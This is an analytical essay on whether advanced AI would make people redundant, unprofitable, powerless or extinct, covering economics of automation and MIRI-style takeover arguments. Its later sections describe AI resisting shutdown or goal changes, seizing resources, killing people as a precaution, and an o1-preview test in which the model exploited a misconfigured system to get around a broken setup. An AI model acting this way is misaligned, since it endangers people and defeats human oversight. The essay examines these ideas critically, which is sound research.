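People often move down this table without noticing. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and seven of the chains, from six speakers, follow the same pattern. In these chains, AI reaches or passes the human level, so people no longer have a necessary role. AI that can run and copy itself then becomes dominant and leaves people "marginalized or obsolete". The pattern goes from outperformed to redundant to powerless, and each step depends on an unstated assumption.

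### From outperformed to redundant

A machine that only matches people doesn't outperform them, and even one that does outperform them may not make them redundant. Suppose a machine spots 90 of the 100 tumours in a set of scans and a doctor spots 80. If the doctor's 80 include 5 of the 10 that the machine missed, the two together can find 95 (ignoring false alarms). The doctor is redundant only if the machine already has everything the doctor could add.

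A machine of unbounded capability may make people redundant by definition, depending on which groups of minds the definition requires it to match. If those groups include teams that the machine itself belongs to, no team of people and machine can beat the machine alone, so people are redundant. If they include only groups of other minds, the machine could beat all of humanity and still do better with some human help.

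Being outperformed can also cause redundancy over time. Doctors who leave every scan to the machine will lose the ability to see what it misses. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's term "enfeeblement" for the general danger that people will lose the know-how they need to maintain their own civilisation.

Genewein and colleagues decided against a stricter definition of superintelligence that provides an exact test for redundancy. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system qualifies if its general intelligence score is virtually identical with and without the help of a large group of people. The test may be very hard to meet, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might still add something to systems far above the human level.

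A system could meet this definition even if people still helped a lot with a few tasks, because the score is a weighted total. Suppose people help only with tasks that together carry a thousandth of the weight. Even if they raised the machine's results on those tasks from zero to perfect, the total would rise by only 0.001.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* bases a similar conclusion on a much weaker calculation. If a machine had a million times human problem-solving capacity, people would have 0.0001% of the total and would therefore, according to the paper, be "computationally irrelevant". But a small share can still be necessary. An eight-letter password takes up about a billionth of an 8-gigabyte laptop's memory, and nobody can use the locked laptop without it.

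### If the machine knows what people want

Genewein and colleagues warn that their definition of "human obsolescence" could be misleading, because they consider people far from obsolete even if people could add no more thinking. They write that "it still takes humans to use ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to produce results that humans find useful and worthwhile.

Whether this is right depends on what people contribute when they use a machine, which includes information about what they want. A machine would not have to ask for this information if it could predict what people want better than their own instructions convey it, and those instructions are often vague or mistaken. Someone planning a house may discover what they want only by rejecting several drafts, but a machine with enough information about them might predict which draft they would accept. Nobody knows how accurate such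 predictions can become.

People also give permission, which no prediction can replace. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still doesn't have the patient's consent. But permission makes a difference only if the machine, or whoever runs it, waits for it.

Finally, no result can be worthwhile to people if there are no people, however well the machine predicts. But this makes people necessary as customers rather than as workers, and only to a machine that exists to serve them. The caveat is a good reason not to call redundant people worthless, but it doesn't show that they would still be needed to do or direct the work.

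### From redundant to worthless

Redundant people are unprofitable only if buyers care about nothing but the result and can get it from a machine for less than a person needs to live on. Chess doesn't meet the first condition, because people still pay to watch grandmasters play, even though a grandmaster's advice would add little or nothing to the best chess programs. The second condition depends on how scarce machines are and what else they could be doing.

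The claim that people would become powerless if their work became unprofitable assumes that they have influence only through work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines influence more carefully, as people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates. People don't lose this ability merely by delegating, just as a company that hires an accountant can still dismiss the accountant. They lose it permanently only if they can no longer change the arrangement and have no realistic way to regain the ability to do so. By this standard, people could also be numerous and prosperous but powerless.

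To conclude that powerless people are worthless, one has to make the moral assumption that only those with influence matter. Few people would accept that assumption once they saw it written down. Torturing a political prisoner is wrong even if the prisoner has no influence over anything.

Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, asks whether the automation of work will bring an irreparable loss of value in human life. This question is easy to confuse with whether people would become worthless. Perhaps automation will bring such a loss, but a person whose life has lost something good still matters, which is why the loss would be bad.

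Things that nobody values can still last, as most pebbles on a beach do until something moves them. Danaher also notes that someone must exist to be obsolete, so death would have to be a further event with its own cause, rather than an extreme degree of obsolescence.

### Four hard cases

The five meanings give different verdicts on real cases.

| | Outperformed | Redundant | Unprofitable | Powerless | Worthless |
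|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human "computers" | At arithmetic | At arithmetic | In that job | No | No |
| Gorillas | By people, at most mental tasks | Mostly | Does not apply | Almost entirely | No |
| A retired parent | Often, at the old job | Often, at the old job | Often | No | No |
| A voter with no special skill | By experts | Perhaps, as an adviser | Not necessarily | Alone, nearly; with others, no | No |

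Until the mid-20th century, "computer" was a job title for people who did long calculations for scientists and armies. Electronic computers then took over the work. As Danaher points out, the machines raised the standard to a level these people couldn't meet, even though they were still as good at arithmetic as before. The occupation died out, much like Butler's clocks, but the people lived on, and some became programmers.

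Those people could move to other work, but a machine that was better at everything would leave no task at which people were still the best. Danaher still doubts that people could become obsolete in general, partly because they serve no fixed list of purposes and keep finding new ones. This reason is weak against a machine of unbounded capability, which would be at least as good at the new activities too. Danaher's stronger reason is that people value some activities, such as games and friendships, mainly for their own sake, so these don't become pointless when someone else does them better. But Danaher grants that a society devoted to work might adapt too slowly, and that some people might then be obsolete in practice.

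Gorillas have almost no say in what happens to their forests, and the main threats to them are habitat loss and hunting. Farmers and miners want their land, and hunters kill them because their meat is useful. They are in danger because they are powerless and have what people want, not because they are bad at tasks. Mountain gorillas have grown in number since the 1980s without becoming more capable, because people decided to protect them. The comparison should therefore worry anyone who expects people to become powerless, whether or not people are still useful.

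A retired parent may earn nothing and live well on a pension, as long as other people honour the claim to it. The children want to see the parent because of who the parent is, and a machine that cooked and talked better would still not be their parent. Old age also illustrates Danaher's distinction between actual and perceived obsolescence. People in Western societies tend to assume that the old have nothing to contribute, even when this is false. Someone can lose a job or be ignored because of this belief, even if no machine has outperformed them.

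A panel of experts might choose better policies than a voter with no special skill, and the voter's advice might not improve their choice. The voter still has influence because the law gives the voter's ballot the same weight as an expert's, so that influence depends on the law staying in force. One vote almost never decides a national election, but voters together can remove a government, so it matters whether "powerless" describes one person or everyone.

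### Günther Anders

The German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) wrote a two-volume work on human obsolescence, published in 1956 and 1980. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, notes that the German title literally means something closer to "antiquatedness". In the first volume, people are out of date more than useless, because their technology has advanced quickly while their imagination, feelings and sense of responsibility have stayed much the same. Anders called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan in Greek myth who gave people fire. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) explains that his main example was the hydrogen bomb. People can kill hundreds of thousands at once but can't imagine or mourn so many deaths. Anders's sense of obsolescence isn't one of the five meanings, because the bomb doesn't do anything people were trying to do better than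 they can.

Anders's "Promethean shame" is closer to feeling outperformed. Pollman quotes Anders's 1942 diary entry about visiting a technology museum during his exile in California. When the complicated machines started up, his companion looked down and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of how clumsy they were compared with the machines.

In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, Anders turned to people without work. He proposed a "workers quotient", the number of workers needed to provide for every hundred, and thought it was falling towards zero in industrial countries. If it reached 5, 95 workers out of a hundred could stop working without anyone going short. Forty years later, most working-age adults in rich countries still had jobs. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, notes that exaggeration was one of Anders's methods. Anders feared that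 people without work would lead a "hellish" existence of empty time in front of the television, even if their standard of living held up. He did not think that people would die out for lack of work.

The same volume describes a belief that would lead from uselessness to elimination. Anders thought that industrial society treated the whole world, including people, as raw material, and denied the right to exist to anything from which nothing could be made. He hated this belief, which people had already acted on, and compared it with the Nazi idea of lives not worth living. If a very capable machine, or whoever controlled it, held this belief, (4) might come true. The cause would be the belief rather than uselessness alone, since one can have no use for somebody and still accept their right to exist.

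Dawsey objects that Anders blamed mechanisation itself and paid too little attention to capitalism. The objection is fair, because automation could leave most people powerless and make the few who own the machines more powerful than anyone before them. It would then be misleading to say that "humanity" had become obsolete.

### Destroyed but not replaced

Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, almost reverses the extreme claim. Xie distinguishes instrumental rationality, skill at finding the means to a given end, from value rationality, the ability to judge what ends are worth pursuing. In Xie's view AI has only instrumental rationality, so it is a tool, essentially no different from a stone axe, and can't take the place of people. But Xie warns that people could destroy humanity by using this powerful tool for terrible ends.

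Xie's supporting claim that current AI can't achieve true innovation is hard to maintain now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The distinction between means and ends also protects people less than Xie suggests. If people alone could judge ends, they would not be redundant for that task, but most might still be unprofitable to employ, because few employers pay anyone to decide what is worth wanting.

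Xie's conclusion can be right even if machines learn to judge ends, because something can destroy people without being able to replace them. A nuclear weapon can't do anybody's job, but a large enough nuclear war could kill most of the people alive. If "obsolete" meant redundant, a proof that people were irreplaceable would refute (3), but it would not show that they were safe.

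## Whether people could still earn a living beside a machine better at everything

People might still be able to earn a living beside a machine better at every task, because machine time is scarce. A machine that is cooking can't also be designing bridges, so the opportunity cost of the meals is the designs its owner goes without. Someone has a comparative advantage in making a thing if they give up less to make it than others do, even if the others make it faster.

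### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals, and a person can make 1 design or 2 meals.

| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Designs given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is 1,000 times as fast as a person at designing but only 50 times as fast at cooking, so people have the comparative advantage in cooking. An owner who wants 100 meals can use the machine for an hour and lose 1,000 designs. Or the owner can trade people 5 designs for each meal and lose only 500. The people need 50 hours to cook the meals and could have made only 50 designs in that time, so they gain 450. Any exchange rate between half a design and 10 designs per meal leaves both sides better off.

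The economist David Ricardo worked out the principle of comparative advantage two centuries ago for trade between countries, but it applies inside a workshop too. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at everything. The apprentice still winds all the bobbins, because an hour the master spent winding would be an hour away from the loom.

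So people can be outperformed at everything without being redundant. Each hour they spend cooking frees a little machine time for something else.

### The ceiling on the wage

The same numbers limit what a person can earn. The machine cooks two meals, an hour's work for a person, in 0.02 hours (72 seconds), so nobody will pay more for that hour of work than 72 seconds of machine time costs. If a machine-hour costs 1,000 dollars, a person can earn at most 20 dollars an hour. If people build more machines and the price falls to 10 dollars, the limit falls to 20 cents. An owner still gains by hiring people at 19 cents an hour, so trade continues even when nobody can live on the wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough.

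An hour's work at 20 cents still buys two meals, because a machine-made meal now costs only 10 cents. People get poorer only if they need things whose price doesn't fall along with the price of machine time, such as land. Suppose a place to sleep costs 5 dollars a night because land is scarce. Someone who works eight hours a day could easily pay that at 20 dollars an hour, but at 20 cents an hour they earn only 1.60 dollars a day.

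Hiring people also takes effort. In the comments on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reader imagines a toddler offering to make dinner from 77 dollars' worth of ingredients and asks at what price you should accept. If instructing a person and checking the results takes more than 72 seconds of machine time for each hour of cooking, the machine's owner loses by employing people, even if they work for free.

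### Restrepo's model

The example doesn't explain how cheap machine time will get or how many people will have work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of a whole economy to find out what happens to wages in the long run. The Yale economist makes two assumptions: AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work,

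work done = L + Q/α

where L is the amount of human labour, Q is the compute that goes into that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. In the cooking example, α is 0.02 machine-hours for each hour of a person's time.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, doing scientific research and keeping order. If the amount of bottleneck work stayed fixed while the economy grew, its value would rise without limit. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

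Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even where people have the comparative advantage. Suppose meals are a bottleneck, people do all the cooking and machines do all the designing. As the number of machines grows, they produce more designs, but the number of meals stays the same. Meals become so valuable compared with designs that some owners switch their machines to cooking. People can still cook, but nobody will pay more for a meal than it costs to make one by machine, so the human cooks' wage is exactly at the ceiling.

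This changes how wages respond to growth. Today more machines usually make each worker more productive, so pay tends to rise with output. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, they simply add to what people produce. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit of compute. A worker earns A × α, where α is the number of units of compute it would take to replace that worker. In the long run A and α stay constant, so the wage levels off while output keeps growing with Q. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. If H is 1 and Q grows from 1 to 99, the share falls from 50% to 1%, although nobody's pay goes down.

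Restrepo estimates computing power in flops, or arithmetic operations per second. At 10^15 to 10^18 flops for each human brain, 8 billion brains would come to at most about 10^28. Total compute might one day reach 10^54, which would require the energy of a great many stars and reduce labour's share to less than one part in 10^26. The share would already be below 1% at around 10^30 flops. Restrepo puts today's total compute at about 10^21 flops, thousands of times less than even the low estimate for all human brains.

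The calculation assumes that replacing a worker takes about as much compute as a brain uses. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that amount. That would not necessarily lower wages, since the same algorithms might make everything people buy cheaper. Workers lose if AI becomes more efficient at their own jobs faster than at producing what they need.

### Work that nobody automates

Restrepo also argues that much of today's work may never be automated, because compute will have more valuable uses. For example, using another data centre to work on fusion power might be more worthwhile than using it to replace hotel receptionists. But the receptionists would keep their jobs only while their pay stayed below the cost of replacing them, so they would not share in the economy's growth.

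The model's most hopeful result is that workers' total pay never falls below what it was before AI, though some individuals could still lose a lot. Restrepo imagines sending a small group of typical workers to a zone without AI, where they work the old way and earn the old wage. In a competitive economy, each worker earns what the rest of the economy would lose if they left. If average pay in the AI economy were below the old wage, moving such a group to the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so average pay must be at least the old wage.

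The argument works only if the zone needs nothing except people. Its workers would also need farmland and energy, and the AI economy might outbid them for both. Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of energy and land, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. That is a good answer for people who own land, but tenants' share of the gain might go to their landlords.

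Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) replied to Restrepo's paper at the conference it was written for. In *Discussion*, they find his approach valuable but consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with none, and they point out that workers today are already somewhere in between. Automation has tended to lower wages when it takes over the most expert parts of a job, so going from today's level to full automation could make workers poorer even if going from none to full would not. They also doubt that people would necessarily earn the value their work adds. The owners of AI might become rich enough to dominate politics and change how the economy shares out income.

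Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can replace everything people sell. Spectators watch athletes partly because the athletes are human and struggling, and no amount of compute can supply that. This is a stronger objection to universal unprofitability than comparative advantage, because if customers won't accept a machine's version, its price doesn't limit what they will pay a person. But being human isn't enough to earn a living this way, since few of the millions of people who can kick a ball could sell tickets. The number of people who could live on such work would depend on how much customers had to spend and how much of it they spent on one another instead of on a few stars.

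Their last objection is about timing. Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, but they note that building it has to be worth the money. They cite a 2024 estimate that, for visual tasks AI could already do, people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. AI could therefore become cheaper than people much sooner in other kinds of work than the estimate for visual tasks suggests.

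Who gets hurt also depends on what holds automation back. In Restrepo's model, if the limit is a shortage of compute, wages adjust gradually and total pay rises. If nobody yet knows how to automate a job, the people who do it can earn a large premium until someone finds out how. Their pay then drops suddenly, when they may already have taken out a mortgage assuming the premium would last.

### Firms that contain both

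Restrepo treats work as a list of separate tasks, but most people work in organisations, where someone who is bad at half the job can rely on a colleague. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model this in *Organizing Intelligence*. All three are at Google DeepMind, and Legg co-wrote the formula for intelligence discussed earlier.

Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. The product needs both skills, and the measure of competence penalises weakness heavily, so a coder or a writer working alone scores only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each scores 5. That team can beat an AI that is better than the average person working alone, which may be one reason AI's test scores have risen faster than its effect on employment.

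The coordinators are bad at both tasks but help a larger team work together. In a human team they earn more than a coder would earn in a firm of coders, even though they score lowest on any individual test.

Imas and colleagues then add AI, which costs 1 unit per copy to run. With no AI, specialists earn 4.15. When AI roughly matches the average person, they earn 2.90. When AI is better than every person at coding and writing but no better than before at working in large groups, specialists still have jobs but earn 0.39, less than half the cost of running one copy of the AI.

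In the superintelligent case, AI also beats everyone at coordination, and AI firms become more productive per copy as they grow. One giant AI firm supplies the large market. The coordinators lose their jobs, but the specialists keep working in a smaller market, where a giant firm can't benefit from its size. The paper stresses that it describes AI around the threshold of superintelligence and does not consider further improvement, so it can't settle what would happen beside a machine of unbounded capability.

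Even near the threshold, the result depends on how little people will work for. In these cases people accept any wage above 0.25, which is what they can get by staying out of the firm. In another case the paper raises this figure to 1, the same as the cost of running a copy of the AI, and gives the AI a score of only 4 at both tasks. Once the AI gets good enough at coordinating, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. At that point the AI is still worse than a coder at coding, a writer at writing and the human coordinators at coordinating, so it is nowhere near superintelligent.

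So people could keep their jobs beside a superintelligence or lose them to a much weaker machine. Whether those who lose their jobs can live without them depends on why they wouldn't work for less than 1. They can if they had savings or a pension worth that much, but not if they needed 1 to pay for food and rent.

### Checking and steering

A common suggestion is that people will still decide what machines should do and check that they have done it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives an economic version of this argument. The cost of getting a machine to do something keeps falling, but checking the result takes human time and experience, which don't get much cheaper. Checking therefore becomes the scarce resource, and pay shifts towards people who can verify results or who will accept legal responsibility when something goes wrong. Firms come to be organised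 so that people set the aims and check the work that machines do.

Catalini and colleagues don't think this arrangement is stable. Experts learn to check work by doing years of routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future experts. The remaining experts have reasons to sell their knowledge as training data, which helps replace them. Employers may also skip the checking, because a firm that releases unchecked work keeps the profit while other people bear most of the risk.

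Checking is a task, so a machine better than people at every task would be better at checking too. An employer would have reason to pay a human checker only if it didn't trust the machine to report honestly, or if the law required a person to take responsibility. Distrust is a serious reason, because a machine might be excellent at checking and still hide what it found. A second machine doesn't fully solve this, since Catalini and colleagues point out that the two may share blind spots. But a person who understands the work much less well than the machine may not catch the dishonesty either, and then the checker's signature might satisfy a regulator without making anything safer.

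### Horses and land

The usual objection to this argument is that horses had a comparative advantage too. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) pairs the question with a passage on how tractors reduced the need for draft horses, many of which were slaughtered for meat. According to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the number of horses in the United States fell from around 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since risen to about 6.65 million. A horse could still pull a plough in 1959, and somebody would presumably have paid something for the work, but not enough to cover the cost of its hay.

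Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect people to do better:

- Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, so there was little to gain from dividing the work between them. AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only a little ahead at others.
- People can use new technology. A farmer can drive a tractor and earn more even though food is cheaper, but a horse can't.
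- People own the AI and will spend much of their new income on things that other people make. Horses owned nothing, and the people who got rich from engines did not spend the money on horses.

The first reason shows only that there will be gains from trade, and the ceiling on wages still applies. Tabarrok grants that people could produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make fell far enough. The second describes the past two centuries well, when machines needed people to operate them. But if a machine can also drive the tractor, the farmer's pay can't exceed the cost of having a machine do it. The third reason is the best, but it depends on people continuing to own the machines and on the owners wanting what other people sell. Tabarrok worries about a future in which everyone lives mostly in virtual reality and spends their income on status goods made by AI.

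Another difference between people and horses is that horses never sold their labour. Their owners decided whether to feed them, breed them or sell them for meat, and stopped breeding so many when engines were cheaper. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's theorem therefore never applied to horses, so their decline doesn't refute it. The theorem compares trading with being left alone, so it covers only those who can refuse to trade and keep what they have.

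The main dispute is whether people would be in that position. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. The arithmetic shows that the stronger side does better by trading than by having no contact, but not that trading is better than taking the weaker side's land. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they often took the land because they could gain more that way.

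In the cooking example, a person who cooks for eight hours makes 16 meals, which saves the owner 0.16 machine-hours, or a little under ten minutes. If the land and energy that keep this person alive could run a machine for more than ten minutes a day, an owner who cared only about output would do better to use them for the machine. The faster machines cook, the less time the person saves, and the more reason the owner has to take the land and energy.

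This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't protect anyone from robbery. Yudkowsky argues that the protection has to come from somewhere else. People are usually protected from each other by laws, by what an attacker would lose in a fight, and because most people would rather not rob their neighbours. A machine would also lose something by taking the land, and it might not want it at all. But both depend on its power and goals, which the theorem doesn't cover.

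### Income without wages

Many people already live on something other than wages, such as a pension, rent or dividends. If most income came from machines, people could live on a share of it. In the example with machine time at 10 dollars an hour, a machine that runs day and night brings in 240 dollars a day before expenses. Someone who owned a tenth of it would receive 24 dollars a day, which is 15 times the most a person could earn by cooking for eight hours.

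People who own nothing could live on public transfers. Restrepo mentions a universal income, and also treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Countries might be able to afford this. If AI made output per person ten times as large, a country could give everyone today's average income by taxing a tenth of its output, which is a lower rate than most rich countries already have.

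For people to live on ownership or transfers, several other things have to go right. Ownership has to be widespread before wages fall, because someone with no wage can't save up to buy shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, as saying that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. If ownership isn't widespread, governments have to be able to tax the owners, who may move their data centres or use their wealth to change the law. Tax revenue in countries with a lot of compute also doesn't automatically reach people in countries with none. People with no economic power might also find it harder to defend their transfers politically.

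Both sources of income also depend on somebody enforcing the claims. A share certificate is worth something only as long as the company, the courts and whoever controls the machines honour it. This matters more if the machines can ignore people than while people control them. But if the claims hold, people could live very comfortably, like the retired parent in the last section, even if nobody's work was worth paying for. Step (4) would then be false.

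### Labour's share today

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This is not necessarily the start of Restrepo's slide towards zero.

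Most of the fall in workers' share of income came before AI could have caused it. *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026) reports that the share, on the same measure, was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. A different measure, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was fairly steady at around 63% in the late 20th century and began a long decline in the early 2000s. Economists' explanations for that decline include earlier technology, the growth of a few very large firms, and higher profit margins. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains also mostly predate AI.

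The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found no sign that the latest fall in the labor share was something new. The share had dropped 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, in a pattern much like those after earlier recessions. As in the previous two downturns, the drop came almost entirely from changes within industries rather than from a shift towards industries that employ fewer people.

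That analysis appeared in June, so it can't rule out a more recent effect. The drop from 51.4% to 49.6% in a single year is fast compared with the average drop of about 0.15 points a year since 1980. AI may have caused some of it. But one year's change can also reflect the business cycle or revisions to the statistics, and the headline figure doesn't separate these causes.

A falling share also doesn't mean falling pay. If national income grows by 10% while labour's share drops from 50% to 49%, total pay still rises by almost 8%. *The false panic over workers declining share of income*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the alarm about the share "vastly misleading". That is too dismissive if the decline continues for decades, but nobody can tell from the share alone whether workers are getting poorer. Better evidence for Restrepo's mechanism would be that pay in the jobs AI can do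 stopped rising and then stayed close to the cost of the compute that could replace those workers.

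## Whether a machine with no use for people would kill them

In its simplest form, (4) is the claim that a machine would kill people because it had no use for them. But having no use for people only removes one reason to keep them alive. Any reason to kill them has to come from the machine's goals, and from what people own or might do that affects those goals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line on this: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

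Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as does MIRI in *The Problem*. The argument has four premises:

- A machine's capability does not determine its goals.
- Whatever its goals are, resources and security will usually help it achieve them.
- People use resources that the machine could use, and they might interfere with it.
- Developers cannot yet reliably give a machine the goals they intend.

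If all of these are true, a very capable machine would probably have goals that nobody chose, and it might well kill people while pursuing them, as a side effect or as a precaution. This is a much better argument than (4). It also doesn't require unlimited capability, only enough to overpower people.

### Capability and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first premise the orthogonality thesis, after the mathematical term for directions at right angles. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) quotes his claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the thesis with David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions and can never produce one. On that view, getting better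 at forecasting the weather would not make a program care whether it rained.

The 2020 paper distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong version, in which nearly every pairing is possible in every environment. The strong version has exceptions, because others may treat an agent differently depending on its goals. The literature review gives the example of an agent that might change its goals so that it always honours contracts. But a machine far stronger than everyone else would have less to gain from making itself acceptable to them.

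A recent objection is that the thesis takes the separation of intelligence and goals for granted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that classical decision theory simply assigns separate variables to what an agent knows and what it wants, whereas in living things the two evolved together. An animal learns what it needs to know to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built in. This seems right about animals, but a wolf's values are not good for sheep. If machines also acquire values as they learn, we still need to know which values. The objection therefore has more to do with how likely training is to produce bad goals than with whether a capable machine could have them.

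Another objection is that a clever enough machine would discover that killing people is wrong and so wouldn't do it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that this objection depends on three controversial claims: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. The last is the hardest to believe, because plenty of people think that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. Even if all three claims were true, people would be safe only if the moral truth favoured keeping them alive, which those who want AI to inherit the world might deny. The paper admits that its defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine's final goals can be stable, which they would not be if moral knowledge could overturn them.

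So the first premise looks sound as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely any particular machine is to have bad goals.

### Why most goals make power useful

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks only as a means to its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so capable agents would tend to share them. Examples are staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. MIRI gives the example of a machine whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. Switching the machine off or changing its goal would also stop the ball from reaching the top, so the machine has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no survival instinct and no hostility toward people.

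Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the best objection to this premise. Something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent can also want some power without wanting very much of it, like most people, who want a salary but don't want to rule the world. The argument for extinction requires that machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would.

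Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent could be in, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Suppose a machine can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it could stay for ever. It cares only about where it ends up, and each of the three final states has a different reward. If we know nothing about which reward goes with which state, the chance that shutting down is best is one in three, so two out of three such machines would avoid it.

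Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the machine can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland eight times out of ten. By the same reasoning, most machines would choose to enter Dreamland. A sophisticated machine might see that the eight states are much the same and treat them as one, but in that case counting states was never a good guide to what machines would do. Thorstad also points out that a machine follows the rewards it has, not the ones it would have if they were shuffled.

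Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the premise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He proves that when we know nothing about an agent's goals, we can't always rank its options by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table gives each agent's chance of an outcome it likes, and the last column adds the option of choosing the outcome directly.

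| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome | Choose the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% | 100% |

The agents disagree about the first two options, so neither gives more power in a sense that would predict what an unknown agent will do. But every agent does at least as well by choosing the outcome, which Tarsney calls absolute power, as by taking any other option. He concludes that the premise may predict little about machines in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. It predicts more about a machine with a good chance of nearly total control, unless that machine already expects to do very well without it. This weakens the critics' case against the extreme claim, because a machine of unbounded capability is the one most likely to have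 such a chance.

One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't always reduce another's. If friends order a pizza together and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real machines will have random goals, and their goals could make seizing power unattractive.

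A machine with modest goals might also stop at a few gigawatts. In MIRI's essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider that AI a failure and build another. He adds that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a badly configured control system and used it to launch a new copy of the program, with a command that printed the secret it was looking for.

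This is good evidence that training can produce systems that get around obstacles, but weak evidence that they would seek ever more resources. A builder can be relentless about finishing a house without wanting the whole street. Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy machine might build a tireless one to do its work. That seems possible, though a machine that preferred a quiet world might see the tireless one as a danger.

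### People as a resource and as a threat

Soares argues that a machine wouldn't leave Earth alone just because space contains far more energy and matter, since it could use both. It could take the Sun's energy and also burn the forests, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He thinks that even a machine that got something out of keeping people would take them apart once it could make something more useful from the same atoms. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes human deaths as a side effect of machines using the world's resources for their own ends.

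Soares also thinks a machine would have a reason to kill people as a precaution. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. He expects killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

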